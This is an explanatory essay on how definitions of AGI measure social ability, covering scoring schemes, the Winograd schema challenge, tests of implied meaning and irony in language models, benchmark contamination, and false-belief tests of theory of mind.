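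Testers first give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people and calculate what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is ten percentiles with no overall total. In the authors' view, a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and one that lags behind people on any of the ten "cannot match the generality of human intelligence".

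*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives social ability more room than the other schemes do, but it profiles only three hypothetical systems. Many good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Existing tests also leave large gaps in some faculties, including social cognition, which for now has too few tests to measure it. When Google announced the paper, it also launched a contest for outsiders to design tests of social cognition and four other abilities. The organisers have since awarded prizes, and in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the one for executive functions with a partner.

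### A system with no theory of mind

Under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that is perfect at everything except theory of mind would lose 2 points and score 98. It might lose another point or so because abilities overlap. For example, a film whose plot depends on a secret would probably confuse it.

Under the DeepMind scheme, a system's result for social cognition depends on how testers combine its parts, which the scheme does not specify. A system that scores 100 for social perception, 0 for theory of mind and 100 for social skills has a simple average of 67. If the median person scores 80, the system falls below the median for the whole faculty. If the tests are so hard that the median person scores only 60, the system comes out above the median despite having no idea what anyone believes. This second outcome is unlikely in practice. Negotiating perfectly requires some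 idea of what the other side wants, so a system without theory of mind would almost certainly do badly on social skills too.

Under both schemes, this system would normally not qualify as AGI, but they give very different impressions of how close it is. A score of 98 makes it look almost finished, while a result below most adults in one of ten basic areas makes it look seriously impaired. The second description would be much more useful to a hospital that wanted software to talk to patients' families.

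Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They warn that a system with a total score of 90 could have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. The profile would show a memory failure clearly, because memory is one of the ten abilities scored. A failure in theory of mind would be harder to identify, because the profile would show only 8 out of 10 for reasoning, and a system that failed at deduction could get the same score.

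A stricter way of averaging the scores doesn't help either. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. It proposes calculating a range of averages that allow this compensation to different degrees, then measuring the area under the resulting curve. A familiar example of a stricter average is the geometric mean, which here is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, written as fractions. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in storing memories gets 90 from the ordinary average and 0 from the geometric mean.

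The system without theory of mind has full marks in nine abilities and 0.8 in reasoning. Under the stricter formula, the geometric mean, it still scores almost 98%, since the tenth root of 0.8 is about 0.978. The score stays high because the scheme averages theory of mind with deduction and pattern-finding before it takes the geometric mean. If theory of mind were one of the ten abilities, the geometric mean would be zero.

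### Which people, and how good they have to be

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, disputes the assumption in both schemes that "human-level" has a definite meaning. People differ by culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the results. Like LeCun, Majumdar regards human intelligence as specialised, and thinks people handle implied meaning well only because they are used to the regularities of their own surroundings. Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" and can't serve as a definition.

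Because people vary, the phrase "human-level" is incomplete, but a definition can fix this by naming the people and the tasks, as both teams try to do. Burnell and colleagues choose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They reason that real-world tasks require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and sharpen at school. This reasoning suits tasks such as algebra, but it is less clear why it should exclude someone who left school at fifteen from a test of whether a machine can tell that a friend is upset. The earlier Levels of AGI paper compared systems with skilled adults, which for a social task might mean therapists or diplomats.

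Few people would match the "well-educated adult" that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard. Full marks require the top grade in advanced high-school exams in at least two sciences, a place in the top tenth on pattern puzzles, and multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything they test, not merely someone with a degree. By contrast, ordinary human performance is enough to earn both points for theory of mind. A historian with excellent judgement about people could therefore score no higher on theory of mind than a physicist who was only average with people, and would lose marks for calculus.

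Beating the human median on all ten DeepMind faculties is also harder than it sounds. By definition, about half of the human sample falls below the median on social cognition alone. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Such people are more common than that because human abilities tend to be correlated. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is one person in eleven. A system that passed would therefore be more evenly capable than most of the people in the comparison, which may be a sensible standard for a machine but is higher than "human-level" suggests.

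### Which tasks, and how often they come up

Majumdar's own definition makes AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, a way of scoring performance and a limit on resources such as time and computing power. The simplest score is the average performance on tasks drawn at random from that mixture:

generality = Σ (share of tasks of type τ) × (performance on type τ)

Suppose the system without theory of mind scores 0 on tasks that require theory of mind and 1 on everything else. If those tasks make up 2% of the total, it scores 0.98, as it does under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. If they make up 30%, as they might on a hospital ward, it scores 0.70. This approach weights social ability by how often a system is assumed to need it, and researchers could check that assumption by watching people at work.

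Majumdar also defines a second score, the highest level of performance that a system reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. If that share is 95% and 2% of tasks require theory of mind, the system scores 1, because its failures fit within the 5% allowance. On the hospital ward, it scores 0. If social tasks rose from exactly 5% of the mixture to slightly more, its score would drop from 1 to 0 although the system had not changed. Majumdar proves more generally that an arbitrarily small change in the mixture of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. A company that tested its software in the accounts department could not assume that the result would hold at the reception desk.

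Experts' forecasts of human-level AI vary widely with how the question describes human work. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Respondents may have pictured writing a report when asked about tasks and a nurse with a frightened patient when asked about occupations, but this is a guess. The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest because AI has advanced so much since 2023, but the 69-year gap is still a good reason to ask what experts mean when they call a system human-level.

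### Whether one score can predict the rest

The choice of tasks would matter less if all abilities were strongly correlated, because a mathematics test would then also predict social ability fairly well. This is partly true of people. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. A single general factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores across a set of tests.

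In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in language models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that best captures the differences between models. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, this sum accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people.

Part of the reason is that newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The share also seems lower among later models. On four of the benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for long chains of reasoning. Krakauer suggests models are starting to specialise, though he says four models are too few to confirm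 it.

He also subtracts the general factor and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialised abilities, but the subtraction itself produces much of the negative correlation. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and five quantities with equal spread that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. Pairs that still rise together, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are better evidence of specialised abilities.

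The choice of benchmarks is the more important limitation for social ability. The five cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and science. None tests whether a model can take a hint, so even a factor that explained all the variation in scores would not show that social ability improves along with the rest. As Krakauer points out, models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers aim for high scores on well-known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without a single underlying ability. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' decision not to assume that AI abilities are related in the way human ones are.

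### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect that the usual human pattern of abilities won't hold in AI. Researchers already describe current models as jagged, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind with such an unfamiliar pattern a "strange intelligence". It may make mistakes that hardly any person would make, even in areas where it is otherwise superhuman. They think AI will probably stay this way because its design, training and the origin of its goals are so unlike ours.

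They conclude that no single number can measure general intelligence without arbitrary choices, because any set of weights has an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. For example, doubling the weight of long-term memory storage lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to 52, while doubling the weight of mathematics instead raises it to 61. More extreme weights can produce almost any score, because GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their weights are one of many possibilities. A profile without a total, as in the DeepMind scheme, avoids most of this objection, although someone still has to choose the faculties and combine the tests within each.

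Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. Judging a machine only on tasks and in surroundings that suit people may be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how badly we cope in the sea. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute that claim. Burnell and colleagues answer more practically that a system with all of people's cognitive abilities would be useful in countless ways. They present their list of faculties as a starting point that later work should revise.

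The objection is much weaker for social ability. A machine that works with people has to understand people, even if it also understands other species. A narrower objection remains about which people it has to understand. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that most Western readers find a hunter-gatherer's way of thinking less familiar than their neighbours', and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral.

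If AI is strange in this sense, a single result on a social test means less than it would for a person. Image classifiers sometimes mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see, and critics take this as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one absurd misreading of a hint would not show that a chat model has no social ability.

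The argument also applies when a model succeeds. If a person can explain why Mary doesn't know about the mouldy chips, we would usually expect them to notice when a friend is annoyed. GPT-5's two points for theory of mind don't justify expecting the same of it, so testers have to check separately whether a model can take a hint, read a face or keep up with a live conversation.

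## Testing whether a system understands context and implied meaning in text

Since the 1950s, researchers have written sentences to test whether machines understand context. The early examples contained ambiguous words that a reader needed only ordinary knowledge of the world to interpret correctly. Written tests of hints, irony and polite refusals came later and have many of the same weaknesses as the early examples.

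### The box in the pen

The best-known early example comes from machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) described a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator into almost any other language has to choose between two words. Anyone who knows English thinks of the playpen at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

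In 1949, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. John's story doesn't mention size, but readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know that a toy box is much bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge too, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know endlessly many facts because they can infer new ones on the spot. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, without having memorised any of this.

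Bar-Hillel concluded that, in practice, translation programs would need human editors. Margaret Masterman, who led a language research unit in Cambridge and had evidently read an early version of his argument, thought a lower standard of translation would do. Masterman (1959) defended translation that was "reasonably idiomatic" and proposed to find what Bar-Hillel's difficult sentences had in common and address that.

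In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that even a machine with an encyclopedia of facts would have to work out which of them mattered to the sentence it was reading. A programmer could write rules for picking out the relevant facts, but the machine would then need more rules to determine when those rules applied, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation, so what matters in it stands out to them.

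If understanding a single sentence can require anything a person knows, a machine that understands sentences in general must already have most of human intelligence. By the late 1980s, AI researchers called such problems "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, where a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving all. Translation was a standard example of an AI-complete problem. The analogy is loose, because nobody has proved that a good translation program could be converted into a program for everything else. Agüera y Arcas revived the idea with the term "AGI-complete". If understanding context were AI-complete, a good test of it would also test general intelligence, which would be convenient for anyone who defines AGI by its grasp of context.

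Language models have since become good translators, although their developers never compiled Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia or wrote Dreyfus's rules. Much as Weaver might have hoped, the surrounding words were enough once the models had trained on a lot of text. So Bar-Hillel was probably right about how people understand his sentence but wrong that no program could translate it correctly. A correct translation of that sentence now proves very little, because people have been discussing it in print for more than sixty years.

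### One word that changes the answer

In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed turning such examples into an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Two years later, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test depends on deception. Some programs did well in short contests of this kind because jokes and changes of subject hid their lack of comprehension. These tactics are impossible when a program can only answer with one of two nouns.

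Each item in the new test, called a Winograd schema, is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase. The name honours Terry Winograd, who published this example in 1972:

"The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence."

Here "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. In a simpler pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big or too small. "It" refers to the trophy when the word is "big" and to the suitcase when the word is "small".

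Testers choose one sentence from each pair at random and ask who or what the pronoun refers to. A program that guesses will score about 50%. So will a program that always picks the nearest noun, since that rule is right for one sentence of each pair and wrong for the other. The same is true of any rule that doesn't depend on the changed word.

The designers also tried to rule out clues in the changed word itself. They rejected a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a pair in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since texts often mention racing cars and speed together. Replacing the racing car with a delivery truck removes that clue. A good item had to be "Google-proof", meaning that a vast collection of text would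 be of little help in answering it. Levesque and colleagues thought it wildly implausible that a program could use statistics to change its answer correctly when "feared" was replaced with "advocated". They concluded that a machine would have to use background knowledge, as people do. They added the condition, which later became important, that nobody had posted the answers on the Web.

Some Winograd schemas require social knowledge. In one, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, and Charlie acts as though it never happened. The pronoun "he" refers to Bob if "he" is described as hurt, and to Charlie if "he" is described as ungrateful. The reader has to know that people expect thanks for generosity and that college is expensive. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that the item might not work as well in a country where college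 is nearly free.

Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and many promising ideas never became usable schemas. The standard collection has only 273 sentences.

### From 58% to 90% in three years

The only contest took place in 2016 at IJCAI, a large AI conference. To win $25,000, a system had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds and come within five points of human performance. Because schemas took so long to write, the first round used sixty ordinary pronoun problems, most of them from books and articles. The organisers had tested the problems on people, who scored above 90%.

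Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that six systems from four teams entered. The best scored 58.3%, after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files, and the worst scored 31.7%. Some problems had more than two possible answers, so guessing could score below 50%. Nobody qualified for the second round, and the organisers never set the actual Winograd schemas. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most teams had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published practice problems, which was useless for new ones.

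Language models soon did much better with a simple method, in which the researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate and checks which version is more probable according to the model. A model that has learned what usually follows "doesn't fit" should give a higher probability to "because the trophy is too big" than to "because the suitcase is too big". In 2018, one such model got 63.7% of the 273 sentences right. In May 2019, a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5% by giving a model extra training on similar pronoun problems, and in November another team reached 90.1%. People had scored 92.1% on about half of these sentences in one study, and 86.5% on the full set in another. GPT-3 reached 88.3% in 2020 without any special training.

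The team that reached 90.1% did not think its model had common sense, and built a harder test called WinoGrande. Paid online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences with a blank to fill in, following instructions to avoid obvious word associations. The team then tried to remove sentences that still gave the answer away by training many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discarding any sentence that more than three-quarters of them got right. This left 12,282 sentences. People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model scored 79.1%. By 2021 a model had reached 91.2%, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Scores for 2026 models are hard to find.

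WinoGrande was also a worse test than the one it replaced. Kocijan and colleagues found items that simple association could solve. In one, a doctor diagnoses one man with anxiety and another with bipolar disorder, and the question is who had terrible nerves. Another mentions round tables and square tablecloths, then asks which were square. The filter often discarded only one sentence of a pair, and by their count 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner. This removed the best feature of the original design, because a system can use a clue such as word order to get the right answer without being tested on the partner sentence, where the same clue would give the wrong one.

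### What the defeat showed

Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped design the challenge, co-wrote its obituary. They conclude that the schemas were easy for people and easy to mark, as they had hoped, but were not an adequate test of common sense. Their main mistake, they say, was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. People seem to use knowledge of trophies and suitcases, but a model trained on half a trillion words can also use patterns that the designers never thought of. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that left the problem of understanding untouched.

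Some of the patterns were obvious. Another group found that simple associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and "it" needs to be repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs but rarely about repairing trees. The collection also covered much less of common sense than its designers had wanted. For example, only one schema requires reasoning about what one person thinks another person knows. Models that chose the right noun often could not identify the correct explanation for their choice.

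Kocijan and colleagues also thought that language models had little common sense in general. That judgement was about the systems of 2022 and is now out of date, but their criticism of the test doesn't depend on it. A model could score 90% with or without common sense, so the defeat of the challenge was weak evidence about whether models had it. It was much stronger evidence that the challenge was not AI-complete. Programs that could do little else had learned to resolve these pronouns, so at least this small part of understanding context did not require general intelligence.

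### How people work out what nobody said

Winograd schemas test whether a system can use context, but not whether it can recognize implied meaning. Once a reader knows who "they" are, the sentence is literal, whereas the colleague's remark about her mother implies "no". The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of unspoken meaning an implicature, and most current tests are based on his 1975 account of how listeners work it out. Linguists call the study of how context adds to meaning pragmatics.

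*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) gives a good example of implied meaning. Betsy went to a talent show where your mutual friend Alex performed. You ask her how Alex did, and she replies, "Alex sang a song," from which you gather that the performance was dull.

Grice thought that people normally cooperate in conversation by following four maxims. They give as much information as the other person needs, say only what they have reason to believe, keep to what is relevant, and express themselves clearly. Betsy's reply seems to break the first maxim. You asked for an opinion, and she gave you a fact you could have guessed. But she was at the show, so she must have an opinion, and she doesn't seem to be trying to end the conversation. The most likely reason she kept her opinion to herself is that it is unflattering. Betsy can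 expect you to reason this way and does nothing to stop you, so you can infer that she meant to convey an unflattering opinion.

The inference depends on what she might have said instead, and she can withdraw it without contradicting herself by adding "and it was wonderful". An implicature therefore differs from the literal meaning of the sentence. If she had answered "Danny's performance was excellent", she would have broken the maxim of relevance, and the expected interpretation would be that she didn't want to talk about Alex's performance.

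The test offers four interpretations of Betsy's remark "Alex sang a song": Alex was dull, Alex sang a song, Betsy really likes talent shows, or Betsy is in love with Alex. The wrong options distinguish someone who took Betsy literally from someone who noticed that she meant something else but guessed badly.

### Scores on indirect replies

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first large tests of implicature in language models, reported in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. They used 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says, "I have to work." For most models, they compared the probability of the exchange followed by "which means no" with its probability followed by "which means yes". They could not get these probabilities for GPT-4, so they asked it to answer yes or no.

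Five people judged each exchange, and the average person agreed with the answer key 86.2% of the time. Models trained only to predict text scored around 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Models further trained to follow a wide range of instructions did much better. GPT-4 reached 82.3% after seeing one solved example, and about the human level when prompted to reason step by step. Ruis and colleagues looked for words that might give the answers away and found none.

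In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) gave all 718 exchanges from the same collection to eight newer models. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 85.8%, almost exactly the human average in the earlier study. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 65.8%, less than the tiny Qwen3-4B and far less than GPT-4 had scored years before. This doesn't show that DeepSeek's model is worse at conversation than GPT-4 was, because Cao and colleagues used different prompts and switched off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score on these exchanges by 4.5 points. Scores therefore depend on the test conditions, and two studies with the same questions may not be comparable.

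### Irony, indirect requests and jokes

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) used short written scenarios to test how well people and models understand irony, metaphor, deceit, indirect requests, humour and broken conversational maxims. The largest models of the time were highly accurate, and when they made mistakes they tended to choose literal interpretations, as human participants did. The gaps between people and models were largest for humour, irony and broken maxims.

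Researchers soon reported models that matched or beat people. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (2024) found that GPT-4 scored 94.0% on dialogue from a Chinese sitcom, against 93.1% for people, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Does GPT-4 surpass human performance in linguistic pragmatics?* (2025), Bojić, Kovačević and Čabarkapa reported that GPT-4 scored higher than anyone who took their test, which they based on Grice's maxims. James Strachan and colleagues also tested understanding of hints and faux pas in a study of theory of mind.

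PILAPS is the best recent guide because it tests the same models on easy and hard material. Cao and colleagues took Hu and colleagues' written scenarios and added sixty items from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, twenty each for humour, irony and broken maxims. In the humour items, the model picks the punchline. Ten native English speakers also answered the sitcom questions. A parallel set in Chinese came from another sitcom. The table gives the percentages correct in English for four of the eight models.

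| | Written scenarios, all kinds | Sitcom humour | Sitcom irony | Sitcom broken maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | not tested | 66 | 85 | 79 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 78 | 95 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88 | 62 | 85 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 27 | 48 | 47 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash outscored the average native speaker on all three kinds of sitcom item in English. In Chinese, it scored higher on humour and irony but one point lower on broken maxims. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would presumably do at least as well. The human sample was small and came entirely from the University of Cambridge. The humour test used twenty jokes, so Gemini's twelve-point lead amounts to two or three jokes.

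The easier written scenarios can make a model seem closer to grasping subtext than it is. Llama-3.3-70B got 78% of them right but did only slightly better than chance on the sitcom jokes, which had five options each. In both languages, all eight models did worse on humour, irony and broken maxims from sitcoms than on those in the written scenarios.

Scores also depended on the language. The four models from American companies averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the four Chinese models averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. A result in English is therefore not enough to show that a system meets a definition of AGI that requires understanding subtext "as people do".

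People don't always agree on implied meaning. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025) describes Slovene tests in which people and the best models both scored only 68% on remarks that broke the maxim of manner, for instance by being needlessly obscure. A model that scored 100% on items like these would agree with the answer key more than people do, so a perfect score is an odd requirement for a system that is supposed to understand remarks as people do.

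### Reading too much into a remark

Most of these tests check whether a system takes people literally when they mean something else. In PILAPS, this was the models' most common error. On irony in the Chinese sitcom, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors but only 15% of human errors. Models can also read hidden meanings into text that has none.

Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, tested whether models understand implied meaning by keeping a question the same and changing the situation. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a stern father asks a daughter who is playing a computer game. When a panicking student asks her classmates, it suggests that she hasn't done hers. The model sees the question with one situation and chooses among five interpretations, most of which would be right in some other situation. The design resembles a Winograd schema in that the model can't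 determine the answer from the words of the question alone.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 67% of 400 difficult items right, while people averaged 88%. Some of the mistakes were uncharitable readings. In one item, a confident older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks the child, with a sheepish expression, to turn the volume down. A model interpreted the question as an apology because it gave too much weight to the expression.

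These mistakes are interesting, but the 21-point gap is much less informative than it looks. Arai and Ren chose the 400 items partly because models and people had disagreed on them, which guarantees low scores for at least some models. They also kept only items on which at least four out of five people had chosen the same answer. The human average appears to come from those same people, in which case it could not have been lower than 80%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. On the full set of 819 items, GPT-4o reached 82%, and the small GPT-5 Nano rose from 41% to 73% when it was told to consider the question, the situation and the speaker's intention in order.

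### Why the tests go stale

A test of context usually becomes less informative after publication, even if nobody cheats. The most obvious reason is contamination, which occurs when the test items get into the text on which developers train new models. The proviso about answers on the Web failed long ago. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one widely used collection of training text contains 58.2% of the original Winograd items. The same collection includes 22 of the 1,267 items in the public part of WinoGrande that researchers normally use for testing. All 22 came from academic papers that had quoted them as examples.

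Models trained on that collection did not do significantly better on the 22 leaked items than on the rest, so contamination doesn't fully explain their scores. Gevers and colleagues then reworded the WinoGrande sentences so that the blank came at the end, and every model they tested got worse. Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and from 88% to 66% on a sample of a hundred original Winograd items. A reader who understood the first version should have no trouble with the second, so the models may have relied on details of the wording. But Gevers and colleagues also changed the scoring method. For the original sentences, they compared the probabilities of the words after the blank, and for the reworded ones, they compared the probabilities of the words that filled it. That change may account for some of the drop. They also tested only older open models.

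Details of wording that give answers away are called artefacts. The repaired roof is one, and newer tests may have their own. The correct punchline in each PILAPS humour item comes from the script, but Cao and colleagues wrote the wrong options themselves. A model might choose the line that sounds most like professional comedy without understanding the joke. It might also remember the line, because transcripts of the series are online. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes to guard against this, but they kept the dialogue. They don't report signs of either problem, and Gemini also did well on irony and broken maxims, where the options did not include a line from the script. Its lead over people on jokes is still the part of the result I would trust least.

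Multiple-choice questions, even unpublished ones, can reveal that a remark has an implied meaning, which people in ordinary conversation have to notice for themselves. A guest who mentions that the kitchen is a bit warm may want someone to open a window, and the host can easily miss the request. A test that asks what the guest meant, and lists "please open a window" among the options, removes the need to notice it. Poor wrong options make the question even easier. *Beyond Understanding* (2025), a study of idioms and proverbs, warns that models can often eliminate an implausible explanation without knowing what the expression means.

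Choosing a good interpretation is also different from giving a good reply. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compared how well models judge whether language suits its context with how well they produce such language. The two abilities were partly separate, so a high score for judging does not reliably predict tactful replies.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to protect a test from contamination is to keep its items secret. Davis wrote sixty more Winograd schemas in 2015 and has never published them. But outsiders can't check the quality of items they can't see, and the history of WinoGrande suggests that such checks are needed. Secrecy can also lead researchers to use unprotected items. The answers to WinoGrande's final test are private, so researchers often report results on the public items instead.

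Rewording old test items takes less work than inventing new ones, but it still takes a lot. Gevers and colleagues had five language models draft new versions of the WinoGrande sentences, then corrected 433 of them by hand. They threw out 82 of the original items for faults such as bad grammar. Three people checked a sample of 100 reworded sentences, and all three accepted only 85 of them. A reworded test also becomes outdated once it is published, so someone has to reword the items again.

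Better wrong options make guessing harder. *Beyond Understanding* took the correct explanation of a proverb and changed a single element, such as who does what to whom, so that the wrong version looked almost the same. This is riskier with hints and irony, because a sensible person is more likely to defend a wrong option the closer it comes to the right one. Arai and Ren dealt with this by asking five people about each item and dropping items without a clear majority. That makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous remarks that cause many real misunderstandings.

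Another approach is to test models on a task that people actually do. *VakyArth* (2026), a test in several Indian languages, has models translate remarks into English as well as answer multiple-choice questions about their meaning. A model that misses the implied meaning may produce a translation that is "fluent but wrong". This returns to Bar-Hillel's test, and its advantage over multiple choice is that a translator has to notice the implied meaning without help. But a translation can preserve a hint by accident. "My mother's staying with us all week" works as a polite refusal in many languages, so a translator could render it word for word without recognising the refusal.

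Kocijan and colleagues recommend larger, less tidy tasks, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it in one's own words. They had considered asking for explanations in the Winograd challenge, but decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark them. Answers that depend on subtext are even harder to mark. A tester could give a model the housewarming conversation and ask it to write the man's next line. "Another time, then" would show that the model had understood the refusal. "Bring her along!" might come from a model that had missed the refusal, or from one that had understood it and written a generous reply for the man, and the tester would have to decide which.

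## Testing whether a system can infer what people believe

Developmental psychologists have a test of theory of mind that concerns one person's belief about one object, and almost every adult agrees on the answer. The housewarming example is less clear-cut, because the man has to guess what his colleague wants, and sensible people could disagree about how he should reply.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

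Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 with a story about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the best-known version, a short skit with two dolls from 1985. Sally hides her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the tester asks the child where Sally will look for it.

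The right answer is the basket. Most three-year-olds say the box, because that is where the marble is, and children usually begin to answer correctly at about four. To do so, they have to keep both locations in mind and choose the one where Sally thinks the marble is, although they know she is wrong. The test requires Sally to have a false belief because, if she had watched Anne move the marble, she would look in the box, and a child who knew nothing about minds could answer correctly just by pointing to the marble.

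A program could still pass by always naming the first hiding place in the story. Testers can catch this by adding a matching story in which the character sees the object being moved, as Sahin, Webb and Frankland did in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026). Another common version replaces the hiding place with a misleading label. A character finds a closed bag of popcorn marked "chocolate", and the tester asks what the character thinks is in it.

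A weakness of both versions is that the tester asks about Sally. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* objects that the question itself may prompt the child to think about what Sally has seen. In ordinary life, people have to consider what others know without being asked.

### Forty new stories and a transparent bag

The Sally-Anne test, a classic false-belief task, appears many times in language models' training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Michal Kosinski therefore had an assistant who did not know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks. He gave them to eleven models. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as a six-year-old would, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic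 tasks don't measure theory of mind in people either.

Kosinski had posted a first version of the study in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out. Ullman (2023) replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, which made small changes to Kosinski's examples that should have made the answers obvious. In one, the bag labelled "chocolate" is transparent. The character looking at it can see the popcorn, so she has no false belief, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she thought it contained chocolate. Other changes kept the plot about the moved object but asked what the person who had moved it believed.

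Someone who understands beliefs knows that Sally's mistake depends on what she could see, and so notices when she can see everything. A model that gives the same answer whether or not she can see everything has probably learned how such stories usually end.

Models may fail the transparent-bag test for a narrower reason. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong, and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that lacks this common sense about containers and sight could still reason correctly about beliefs once told what the person had seen.

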